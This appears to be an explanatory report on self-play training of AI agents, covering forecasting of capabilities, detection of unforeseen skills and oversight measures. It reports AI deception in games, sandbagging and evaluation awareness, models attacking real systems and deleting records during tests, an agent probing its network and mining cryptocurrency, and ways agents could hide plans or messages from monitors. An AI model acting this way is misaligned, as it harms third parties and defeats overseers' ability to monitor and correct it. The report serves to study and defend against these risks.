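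The researchers checked whether longer prompts alone might explain this. In a version where the notes kept growing during use, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful requests. When they replaced the notes with an equal length of descriptive detail in the system instructions, it carried out 38%, almost the same as at the start. The notes described how to complete tasks and contained little about when to refuse, so they made the agents more inclined to act. Adding notes about past refusals reduced the problem, but the agents then also refused some harmless requests.

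*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar and finances. The assistants could update their instructions, memory or tools over a series of ordinary tasks. In one case, an assistant learned a useful lesson from feedback on an early task, then applied it too broadly and disclosed access information that a later task didn't require. A matching assistant that had never updated itself didn't disclose that information.

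The benchmark has 48 such sequences, and every model tested had failures that the researchers traced to its updates. The researchers searched for tasks on which the updated assistant would fail, starting from safety tests that the other assistant had already passed, so the results don't estimate how often assistants fail in normal use. They do show that useful lessons can turn into unsafe habits, which is a problem for any system that keeps learning, with or without opponents.

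### Deception without further training

Finished models also deceive each other in games they have not trained on. *Four Bridges* (2026) presents a game in which one agent knows something that the others don't. Eight frontier models deceived the others at an average rate of 73%, ranging from 6% to 100%. When the uninformed agents knew that one agent had extra information, but not which one, deception fell in six of the eight models, which fits the idea that suspicion makes lying less attractive. It stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6.

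*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents said they would do with what they did in a game about sharing a limited environment. The two differed in 44% of cases when the rules did not permit lying and in 65% when they did. Most of the mismatches were bluffs, in which an agent announced an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked a different target. This measure may overstate deception because it also counts cases where an agent simply changed its mind.

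These rates don't show where the behaviour came from. *Four Bridges* speculates that models learn how deception works from human writing and that later reinforcement learning may encourage it when it increases reward. If so, a language model can acquire the skill without anything like human evolution, and competitive training would mainly affect how often and how well the model uses it. Researchers who measure deception only after such training could therefore attribute to competition something the base model already did.

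## How far can the outcome be predicted before training?

Developers can sometimes forecast how strong a self-play system will become, but they have much less basis for predicting which skills it will learn or when. For example, someone who had correctly predicted AlphaGo Zero's win rate would still not have known that it would come to prefer previously unknown corner sequences.

### Forecasting strength

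A scaling law is a formula that relates a system's performance to resources such as network size or computing power. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, measured such laws for small agents trained with AlphaZero's method. The agents played Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. The researchers trained every size of network six times, each time with a different random seed, which is the number that fixes a run's random choices. For two fully trained agents with N₁ and N₂ parameters, the law gives the first agent's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

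expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + (N₂ ÷ N₁)^α)

The exponent α determines how much an agent's size affects its playing strength. It was 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. At 0.88, an agent with twice as many parameters as its opponent should score 65%, and one with ten times as many should score 88%. A similar law held for training compute, with an exponent of 0.55 in both games.

The law breaks down near perfect play, where agents have nothing left to improve. The exponent also varies between games. Using data from an earlier study of the board game Hex, Neumann and Gros calculated an exponent of about 1.3 for computing power, more than twice their own figure. They could not explain the difference and were unsure whether their results would apply to Go and chess. A developer would therefore have to train small agents on the specific game and extrapolate from their results.

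In two other games, this extrapolation would have been badly wrong. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on checkers and Oware, both games in which players capture pieces until few remain. Strength rose steadily with network size up to a point, and then larger networks played worse. Oware agents trained with different settings became stronger still, so the first set had not reached perfect play.

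The researchers think the rules are responsible, because both games tend to end with a nearly empty board and so the same late positions keep recurring. In Oware, larger networks evaluated these positions more accurately but openings less accurately, and openings matter far more for winning. The largest network first improved on early positions and then lost some of that improvement. A law fitted only to the smaller networks would not have predicted this.

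For self-play in language models, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of target theorems that their solver had proved after C attempts:

share proved = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, and B controls how quickly the curve approaches it. M is the number of attempts needed to get halfway from R₀ to A. With a start of 40% and a ceiling of 66%, for example, the solver would have proved 53% of the theorems after M attempts.

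The estimated ceiling was fairly stable. Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to 100 random halves of the data, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.1%. When they left out the last 30% of the run, the estimate fell by 1.6%. This second check is closer to a real forecast because the random halves included results from the end of the run.

But both checks used data from a single run, so they don't show how much the ceiling would change if the team trained the model again. Nobody can observe the true ceiling either. The team also excluded the first 100,000 attempts, when progress was unusually fast, so a very short pilot run would have been a poor basis for prediction. The curve predicts how many of these theorems the solver will prove, not which ones or what techniques it will learn.

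### Why skills are harder to predict

Learning can be unpredictable even in rock-paper-scissors. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, modelled two players who gradually shift towards the moves that have worked best for them:

growth rate of a move's frequency = the move's average payoff − the player's average payoff

When ties were worth nothing, the frequencies followed regular loops. When each tie instead gave one player 0.25 points at the other's expense, learning became chaotic from some starting points, so tiny differences in the starting point grew exponentially. In one case, a difference doubled about every 14 units of the model's time, growing roughly a thousandfold in 140 units. Learning was chaotic if the first player began by choosing paper 3% of the time, but regular if that player began at 4%.

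The players' long-run average payoffs were the same in either case, so a forecast of those averages could be accurate even when nobody could predict the players' moves.

Chaos becomes more common with more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied a similar kind of learning in games with random payoffs. As they added players, the range of conditions in which learning settled on a single outcome shrank towards zero. When players had long memories and shared interests, learning settled on any one of several outcomes. Cooperative training might therefore avoid chaos, but its outcome could still depend heavily on its starting conditions. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives an example of a population that settled down when its agents learned slowly, but became unstable or chaotic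 when they learned faster.

Prediction also has a formal limit. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves that learning in a suitably constructed game can carry out any computation a computer can. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, so none can determine whether learning in an arbitrary game will ever reach a given state. This is a worst-case result, so learning in particular games may still be predictable, just as programmers can tell that many particular programs will stop.

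All these models track simple lists of probabilities. They contain no neural networks, and they don't keep a pool of past opponents, which can reduce cycling when it is used. They show that chaotic learning is possible, but not that it is common in large training runs.

Neural networks are also sensitive to small differences. *Forking* (2026) repeated a training run with the same random seed, and the measured error differed by about 0.00001 by the second step because the computers' arithmetic was not exactly repeatable. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that even extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, though this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. However, two networks with quite different parameters can have the same skills.

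### When runs repeat themselves

Baker and colleagues saw the same phases recur across their hide-and-seek runs, probably in part because each phase creates the need for the next. For example, seekers have little use for a ramp until the hiders have built a fort. AlphaZero rediscovered popular human chess openings, which also suggests that some games lead different learners to the same strategies. When several strategies work about equally well, as in sumo wrestling, chance has more influence on which one an agent learns.

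In their later study, Neumann and Gros found that agents judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the common positions were harder to analyse. How often a problem appears in training may therefore be a better guide to what an agent will learn than how difficult the problem looks to a person.

A repeatable result is not always foreseeable. Nobody expected box surfing before it first appeared. One complete run can help predict another under the same conditions, but it is less useful for predicting a longer run or one in a richer environment, where further phases may appear.

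In ordinary reinforcement learning for language models, scores can vary less between runs than behaviour does. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs from the same checkpoint with different seeds reached success rates of 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8% on familiar kinds of task. Three near-identical runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) differed by about 2 points. But in *Why2Speak* (2026), a measure of the model's behaviour was positive in two runs and negative in a third, although all three used the same reward. None of these models trained against adapting rivals, and such training could add to the variation.

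### Copying a run midway

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed testing how much chance matters by training a system for a fixed period, making several copies, continuing each with a different random seed, and measuring how far the copies diverge. The idea comes from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked whether evolution would produce human-level intelligence again if it were rerun, and argued that it probably would not. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the evidence since then has been mixed.

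For example, researchers could copy a hide-and-seek run ten times after 100 million games and continue each copy to 500 million. If all ten copies discovered box surfing, the discovery was probably already very likely after the first 100 million games. If only three did, a developer relying on a single pilot run would have had roughly a 70% chance of missing it. Copying the run at earlier and later points would show when the outcome became settled.

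A brief literature search found similar tests, but none that applied this test to agents trained by self-play, though an example may exist. Ecoffet and colleagues drew inspiration partly from experiments on digital evolution, in which computer programs reproduce and mutate. Kwok and colleagues did similar work, but they compared the networks' parameters and internal activity, and their abstract does not mention self-play. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes copying reinforcement-learning runs midway. The copies inherited the same random state, and the researchers deliberately changed the situations in which some of them trained, so the experiment tested the effect of an intervention rather than of chance.

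The *MLToolBench* runs shared a checkpoint and used different seeds, as the test requires, but they included no opponents, and the comparison covered only success rates. Self-play might behave differently. Kwok and colleagues found that sensitivity fades during training, but in self-play a chance discovery late in training can change what every opponent needs to learn.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

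Developers need to know when an ability will appear so they can have safeguards ready. According to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly as models grow. In the same year, Wei and colleagues found that on some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words, models performed at chance until they reached a certain size and then improved rapidly.

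Schaeffer and colleagues responded in 2023 that some of these jumps result from the way researchers measure performance. Suppose that a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer will make steady progress look sudden:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
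|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same effect for any test with a pass mark. The underlying score can rise smoothly while the reported result switches from fail to pass.

The choice of measure does not explain every sudden jump in ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a reply by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once a model's error on its training text falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains even with smoother measures. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the measure accounts for some reported jumps, but that researchers have also observed sharp changes in continuous measures and inside networks. It remains unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in how the model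 works.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the clearest examples of a real change. It covers small language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size that differed in their random starting parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from model to model.

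The researchers tracked a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. It stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. At the same time, the network's attention mechanism learned which earlier parts of the sequence to draw on. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, that checkpoint gained most of the ability, so the jump reflected a change inside the network. For an ability like this, a forecaster could estimate the chance that a model of a given size will have it by a given training step, but could not predict when a particular run will acquire it.

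These models learned from text. Self-play makes it harder to judge when an ability will appear. An agent's win rate against a copy of itself stays near 50% however much both improve, so a real advance may not show in the training score. Tests against fixed opponents would reveal some of this progress, and smoother measures could reveal more, but only for abilities that somebody has thought to measure. Researchers who expect a model to learn arithmetic can count its correct digits, but nobody had a reason to measure how close the seekers were to discovering box surfing before it appeared.

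## How would an unforeseen capability be detected?

To detect an unforeseen capability, developers would probably have to save copies of the agents throughout training and test them on tasks they were not trained on, because training scores show little about what agents have learned. But most tests are designed to find a skill that somebody has already thought of, and the most capable language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

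### Why training scores miss new skills

A team's reward can fall even as it learns something new, so someone who tracks only reward could miss a new capability. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' last discovery was to lock every spare box so that the seekers couldn't surf on one, but the hiders' reward kept falling. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* suggests that this was because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

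A steady reward in self-play doesn't show whether the agents are improving, since both sides may be improving equally. Elo ratings help by comparing an agent with its earlier versions. A gain of 200 points, for example, means the new version should score about 76% against the old one. But the rating doesn't show whether the agent invented a new trick or only got better at an old one.

Baker and colleagues also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps, and how many they locked. Fort building showed up clearly in these figures, but box surfing, which nobody had expected, increased box movement only slightly. The figures showed how far a box moved but not where it went, and the researchers could interpret them because they had watched the games. They warned that useful statistics would become harder and more expensive to design as simulated worlds grow.

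Researchers also tend to measure what they expect to see. In one variant of the game, the hiders lost reward whenever a seeker ate one of 50 food pellets, and Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around the food. Instead, two hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, and a third fetched a box to wall them in. Researchers who only counted moved boxes could easily have concluded that the hiders were building a fort around the food.

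An opponent can also keep an agent from showing a skill. Once the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, the seekers had few chances to use one, whether or not they still knew how. To find out, a researcher could match the current seekers against hiders saved before that defence appeared. The XLand researchers used this kind of comparison to find that their agent dominated weaker versions of itself.

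### Testing agents on tasks outside their training

Baker and colleagues proposed transfer tests as a more direct measure. They gave agents trained on hide-and-seek five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and controls, allowed some further training, and checked whether the earlier training helped. They compared these agents with agents that had no earlier training and with agents trained to seek out situations they had rarely met.

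| Test | What the agent had to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall, then report how many went left and right | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box among six rooms, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Work out the right order in which to lock four boxes | Slightly better than both |
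| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each of up to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained agents, but slightly slower to learn |

The hide-and-seek agents did better on three of the five tests, by small margins. The shelter result is the most useful for judging the method, because the agents had built forts in millions of games but showed no sign of that skill on the test. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were so entangled in the network that further training could not easily reuse them. Any head start the agents had probably came from better perception rather than from skills such as building. A poor result on a transfer test is weak evidence that an agent lacks a skill, since these agents failed to show one they were known to have.

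Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on agents saved during each of the six phases. In lock and return, which requires memory, the agents improved with every phase, and those from the last phase did 20% better than those from the first. On the two construction tests, agents from the first phase, before any agent had used a box or ramp, did about as well as those from later phases.

Object counting followed a different pattern. Agents from the first phase were extremely good at it, better than agents from any later phase or either comparison group, but further training removed the ability. A developer who tested only the finished agents would not have known it had existed. Counting boxes is harmless, and the result comes from only three runs, but a dangerous skill could appear and disappear in the same way.

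### How often to test checkpoints

Testing checkpoints during training can catch a temporary skill if the tests are frequent enough. If a skill lasts for 300 updates, tests every 1,000 updates have a 30% chance of falling within that period, and tests every 300 updates are certain to. A full set of capability evaluations would be expensive to run that often, so a developer might run a short set frequently and the full set occasionally. Saving extra checkpoints costs much less than testing them, and lets the developer find out later when a skill appeared.

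With language models, the developer needs to give the base model the same tests and the same number of attempts as the trained model, to tell new skills from old ones that have become more reliable.

Das and colleagues used a strict form of this comparison on personal assistants that rewrite their own instructions. When an updated assistant failed a safety test that the unchanged version had passed, another model judged on a five-point scale whether the failure could be traced to a particular update. The researchers counted only failures that scored 4 or 5. A developer could compare a self-play checkpoint with its base model in the same way, but finding the cause of a failure would be harder because self-play changes the network's parameters and leaves no written instructions for a judge to read.

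### Having another model watch

Tests check for a list of skills, but an observer can notice one that isn't on it. People observed the agents in hide-and-seek, but Baker and colleagues expected this to become impractical as environments grow. An obvious alternative is to have another AI model observe the agents.

*Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) uses a model to review recordings of a team as it trains in small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The team fights units controlled by the game. After each round of training, a 7B model that can process video receives a recording of one battle, the team's win rate and a list of its earlier tasks, then recommends what the team should practise next.

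In one case, the team had a win rate of zero, but the recording showed it clearly outnumbering its enemies and then losing to the last one. The video model recommended more practice on the same battle, and the team's win rate rose to about 80%. Judged by its score alone, the team would have seemed to have no ability, though it was close to winning. This is encouraging for detection, because developers want to find a dangerous skill before it fully works.

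To measure how much the video contributed, Pantè and colleagues repeated the process with only the text. They then trained both sets of agents further on three battles that neither had seen. The final win rates were 84%, 76% and 53% with video, and 0%, 21% and 51% with text alone. The text-only version was a weak comparison in the second battle, where choosing tasks at random led to a win rate of 59%, but the video clearly contained useful information that the scores did not.

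Spotting danger is harder than choosing practice tasks, and a missed warning could be far more serious than a poor recommendation from the video model, which wastes some training time. Pantè and colleagues did not test whether their model could recognise an unfamiliar or harmful skill, and they mention earlier work that found video models unreliable even at judging whether an agent had completed its task. Inspecting one recording per round would also miss anything rare. But the inspection took only about 1% of the total training time, so a developer could have a model watch many more games. For agents that work with software, the same approach would mean having a model read their commands and messages.

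### Looking inside AlphaZero

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a network, so in principle it could reveal a skill before the agent uses it. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) followed AlphaZero through a million training steps. They chose chess ideas that a computer can score, such as whether a player can capture the opposing queen. For each idea, they built a probe, a simple formula for predicting the score from the network's internal activity. If the probe works on new positions, the network carries information about that idea.

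The researchers measured the probes' accuracy with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. One probe predicted how Stockfish, a conventional chess program, would evaluate a position. Its r² was very low at first, began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps, passed 0.75 by 64,000 and levelled off at about 128,000. Many other ideas began to appear at around 32,000 steps, and the program being trained rapidly changed its choice of opening moves in the same period. A second training run gave very similar results.

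Much of the change took place in the first 13% of training, and many ideas began to emerge just 3% of the way in. If a developer had tested ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the first would have come at step 100,000, after most of the change had happened. Tests that start close together and then spread out, for example by doubling the interval each time, would track the change much better.

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the agent uses it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) therefore studied AlphaZero in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, using probes to test whether the network encoded an idea and specially prepared positions to test whether the program could win with it. The results suggest that the network can represent an idea before the program's search uses it. For the bridge, a standard way to link two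 stones, partial information combined into usable knowledge about 60% of the way through training. If other systems learn in this order, probes could give some early warning of a new capability.

Probes share the main weakness of ordinary tests, which is that a person has to define each idea before testing for it. When a probe fails to find an idea, the network may lack it or may store it in a form that a simple formula cannot read. McGrath and colleagues did learn something they had not looked for by examining a probe's largest errors. In 12 positions the probe's score for White was far higher than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search, which explains this pattern, but an unexplained pattern could lead researchers to an unfamiliar skill.

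### Can experts understand what a network has learned?

Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas that nobody had named. They compared two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and collected positions in which the two chose different moves. This approach is promising for detection in general because it starts from what changed between two checkpoints and needs no list of skills to look for.

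The researchers discarded 97.6% of the candidate ideas when they tested whether another AI system could learn them, then removed 27.1% of the rest for not being new enough, which left fewer than 2%. Some of the discarded ideas were probably familiar or applied to only one position. Others may have been real but hard to teach, and a developer looking for danger couldn't safely ignore those.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

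| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Puzzles in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but one solved only one more puzzle than before. The two rounds used different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty, and no control group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The practice failed to teach one idea, giving up material for space. A grandmaster found the right move in an early puzzle on this theme and the wrong one in a later puzzle.

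Experts may learn more over longer periods. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research that found human Go players improved by learning from the creative moves of superhuman programs. But that happened over years and in public, with many players studying the same games, while a developer deciding whether to continue a training run may have only days.

### Why strength can hide weakness

KataGo, the strongest Go program with openly available code, learned mainly by self-play and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. The attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. In the main version of the attack, KataGo forms a ring of stones around a small group, wrongly evaluates the ring as safe, and loses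 it. Human experts can learn the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

The attacker could defeat KataGo, the strongest Go program available, but it plays Go poorly, and an ordinary rating would have placed it low. KataGo's own rating did not reveal its weakness either, because sensible opponents rarely create the positions that expose it. An average score can therefore miss both a serious weakness and a powerful but narrow capability.

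Amateurs can easily learn to defend against the attack, so the weakness seemed fixable in a superhuman program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examines three attempts to fix it.

| Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer started some self-play games from positions based on the attack | A new attacker won 91% of games with a different trick, using 6% as much computing power as KataGo's training |
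| The researchers alternated between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds | A separately trained attacker won 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defender |
| The researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design | Attacks based on rings of stones still worked |

In the first two rows, the program examined 512 continuations per move. More search usually helped the program but did not remove the weakness. Another attacker won 56% of its games against a KataGo version from May 2024, even when that version examined 65,536 continuations per move.

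In the second repair, the final defender could beat all eight of the attackers it had learned to resist, so a developer who tested it only against those would have concluded that the repair had worked. But it lost to an attacker that had played no part in its training. Developers should therefore keep some tests entirely separate from training. A newly trained opponent is especially useful for this because it can find a weakness that nobody has described.

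Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible, because an opponent that is equally strong and reasons in the same way may never push the agent into the situations where its judgement fails. This explanation is plausible but not established, since they reached it mainly by ruling out the type of network as the cause.

### When a model recognises a test

The methods so far assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. That was safe to assume of a chess program, but it is much less safe with a frontier language model, which may recognise the test. Monitoring models in ordinary use may not make up for this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that such monitoring is getting harder too. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends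 in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. The institute had expected some decline. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) had drawn on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the suspicion affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated judge found such an effect in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of how large the changes were, or whether they made the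 model look better or worse. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how far to discount the audit results.

The main worry about capability evaluations is that a model could deliberately do badly on them. In self-play, an agent rewarded for winning has a reason to use its full ability during training, so records of its ordinary games may reveal a skill that it would hide in a special test.

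A model may also mistake a real situation for a simulation. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test by tampering with software that others might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were not real and justified this with invalid arguments. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

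Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing in the test is real. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised, however, is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

### When written reasoning stops being informative

A chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. Das and colleagues found that their updated assistants reasoned about safety differently from the unchanged ones, and that a monitor reading this reasoning could reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. Such monitoring works only while the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

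Training could break the link between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty equally well by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Either way, the developer would see fewer mentions of shortcuts and might think the training had worked, even if the model was taking as many as before.

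Self-play could create the same pressure without any such penalty. If an agent's opponent can read its reasoning, writing down a plan helps the opponent defeat it. Training would favour agents that keep their plans out of the text, so people reading the text wouldn't see those plans either. Developers can avoid this particular problem by hiding each agent's reasoning from its rivals.

### Messages that people cannot read

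Agents that train together may also learn to communicate in ways an observer can't understand. The crewmates that learned to stay silent in Among Us, so that only the imposter spoke, had found a very simple signal of this kind. Language models could hide much more in ordinary text. If a message has 30 places where either of two words would fit equally well, the choice of words could encode any of 2³⁰ (more than a billion) hidden messages, and the text would still read normally. A reward for the team's success gives the agents no reason to avoid such a code if it helps them.

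Researchers can look for a private code by having a separate model reword each message before it arrives, while keeping its plain meaning. If the team then does much worse, the exact wording may have carried extra information. The rewording might also have lost an important detail, so researchers should repeat the test with agents that did not train together. If only the team that trained together does much worse, a private code is the more likely explanation. The test can still miss signals that survive rewording, such as the order of the points or when a message is sent.

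### What a group can do that its members cannot

Evaluators learn little about what agents can do as a team by testing them one at a time. In hide-and-seek, before the seekers could move, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. Some defences were possible only because the hiders divided the work. Similarly, a group of software agents might complete a harmful project even though each agent handles only a part that looks harmless.

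A group should do better than one agent because it makes more attempts, so it should be compared with the same number of agents working separately. If one agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of ten independent copies solves it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If ten agents that can communicate solve it 85% of the time, the extra 20 percentage points come from working together. Repeating the test with the base model would show how much of that gain came from training.

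Test results also depend on an agent's partners. An agent may perform well only with the partners it trained with, or behave badly only towards weaker ones, as XLand's agent did. Useful tests would therefore pair the agent with copies of itself, older checkpoints and unfamiliar agents.

### A schedule of tests for one training run

Suppose a developer plans to train a language model by self-play for 10,000 updates. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes programming tasks. Two other copies, the solvers, work on each task together and can message each other. The developer saves a checkpoint every 100 updates and runs the following tests.

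| When | Test | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | All capability evaluations on the base model, with many attempts per problem | Skills that the model already has |
| Updates 100, 200 and 400, then every 500 updates | A short set of 50 capability evaluations | Fast early changes and temporary skills |
| Every 500 updates | The latest checkpoint and the previous one on the same tasks, with another model reading the records wherever they differ | Skills that are not on the list |
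| Every 2,000 updates | All capability evaluations, after brief practice on similar problems | Skills that the model does not show at first |
| Every 2,000 updates | Two solvers working separately, together, and together with reworded messages | Group skills and private codes |
| Updates 5,000 and 10,000 | A newly trained opponent that searches for tasks on which the model behaves badly | Weaknesses and habits that ordinary tasks do not bring out |

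Suppose the short tests at update 3,500 show that the model's success rate at finding security flaws in software has jumped from 2% to 20%. The developer first has to check that the jump is real. Running 50 evaluations at each of the 20 regular tests makes 1,000 comparisons, and if each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there will be about ten false alarms even if nothing has changed. A second test on new problems would rule out most of these. Testing the saved checkpoints from updates 3,100 to 3,400 would then show roughly when the skill appeared, and the developer might find the cause in the tasks from that period. The developer would still have to decide whether to continue the run.

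This schedule would miss a lot. A skill that appeared after the first few hundred updates and lasted only 150 updates would have a 30% chance of being present during one of the short tests. If the tests missed it, the saved checkpoints would still contain it, but nobody would have a reason to look there.

Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If the model does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, there is a 61% chance that it won't do it in any of 500 test tasks. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 tasks, and far more if the behaviour were rarer or appeared only in unusual circumstances.

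A model that recognised the capability evaluations and deliberately underperformed could pass them all. The model that reads the records might also see a new skill but miss its importance, as a person might have dismissed the first seeker on a moving box as a simulator fault. The tests also involve at most two solvers at a time, so they could not show what twenty would do together.

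## What oversight would this kind of training need?

Oversight would need to begin before training starts, because tests at release come too late to prevent harm done during training. Developers can control which computers the agents can reach, how the rules and rewards work, which tasks the agents may set each other, how long training runs, and who may use the finished model. Companies already apply some of these controls to ordinary reinforcement learning, but there is little evidence on how well they would work in self-play.

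### Isolating the agents

A sandbox is a computing environment that isolates an agent from outside systems. Hide-and-seek agents hardly need one, since they can only move around and rearrange objects in a simulator. An agent that writes and runs programs works on a real computer, so the developer has to close every route from that computer to others.

A sandbox failed during the training of ROME, a language-model agent for software tasks. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a research team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, found the agent trying to mine cryptocurrency. The team learned of this not from its training records but from a firewall, which had flagged attempts to probe the internal network and traffic from the training servers that looked like mining.

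The researchers first suspected an outside attack or a misconfigured network. But the alerts recurred over several runs, at times when the agent was using tools and running code. In one case the agent opened a connection that could have let an outside computer control the server. None of the tasks called for mining or such a connection.

This evidence does not establish the headline's claim that the agent "freed itself". In *sfv's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, sfv interpreted the case as an apparent attempt by the model to copy itself to an outside computer. A commenter objected that the connection would have been almost useless to an agent already working inside the server, but very useful to an outside attacker. The agent might have installed a software package containing someone else's malicious code. The matching times don't rule this out, because the agent would have started the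 installation itself. The full logs could show which explanation is right.

Whichever explanation is right, the training servers could contact outside computers, which they should not have been able to do. The case is therefore good evidence for isolating such servers more strictly, but not for the dangers of self-play, because ROME did not learn by adapting to rivals.

Anthropic's models have also reached real systems during tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in security exercises that an outside partner had built. Each model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, then entered a security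 company's database using credentials from a computer that had installed the package. The other two models broke into unrelated third parties' systems, and one of these models stopped after identifying the systems as real.

Each incident involved one model working alone, so the incidents show nothing about what agents learn from each other. They do show that a single wrong setting can defeat a sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on that one layer of defence and describes several additions:

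- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before each test.
- The instructions state what the model must not do. Telling it that it has no internet access can backfire if the statement is false, because the model may then doubt that anything it reaches is real.
- A monitor watches for escape attempts. It blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
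- Before testing begins, the model tries to break out under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

In self-play, developers would have to repeat the escape attempt during the run, because an agent's failure to get out at update 100 is little evidence that its successor will fail at update 5,000. The seekers in the hide-and-seek experiment, for example, learned to surf on boxes only after hundreds of millions of games.

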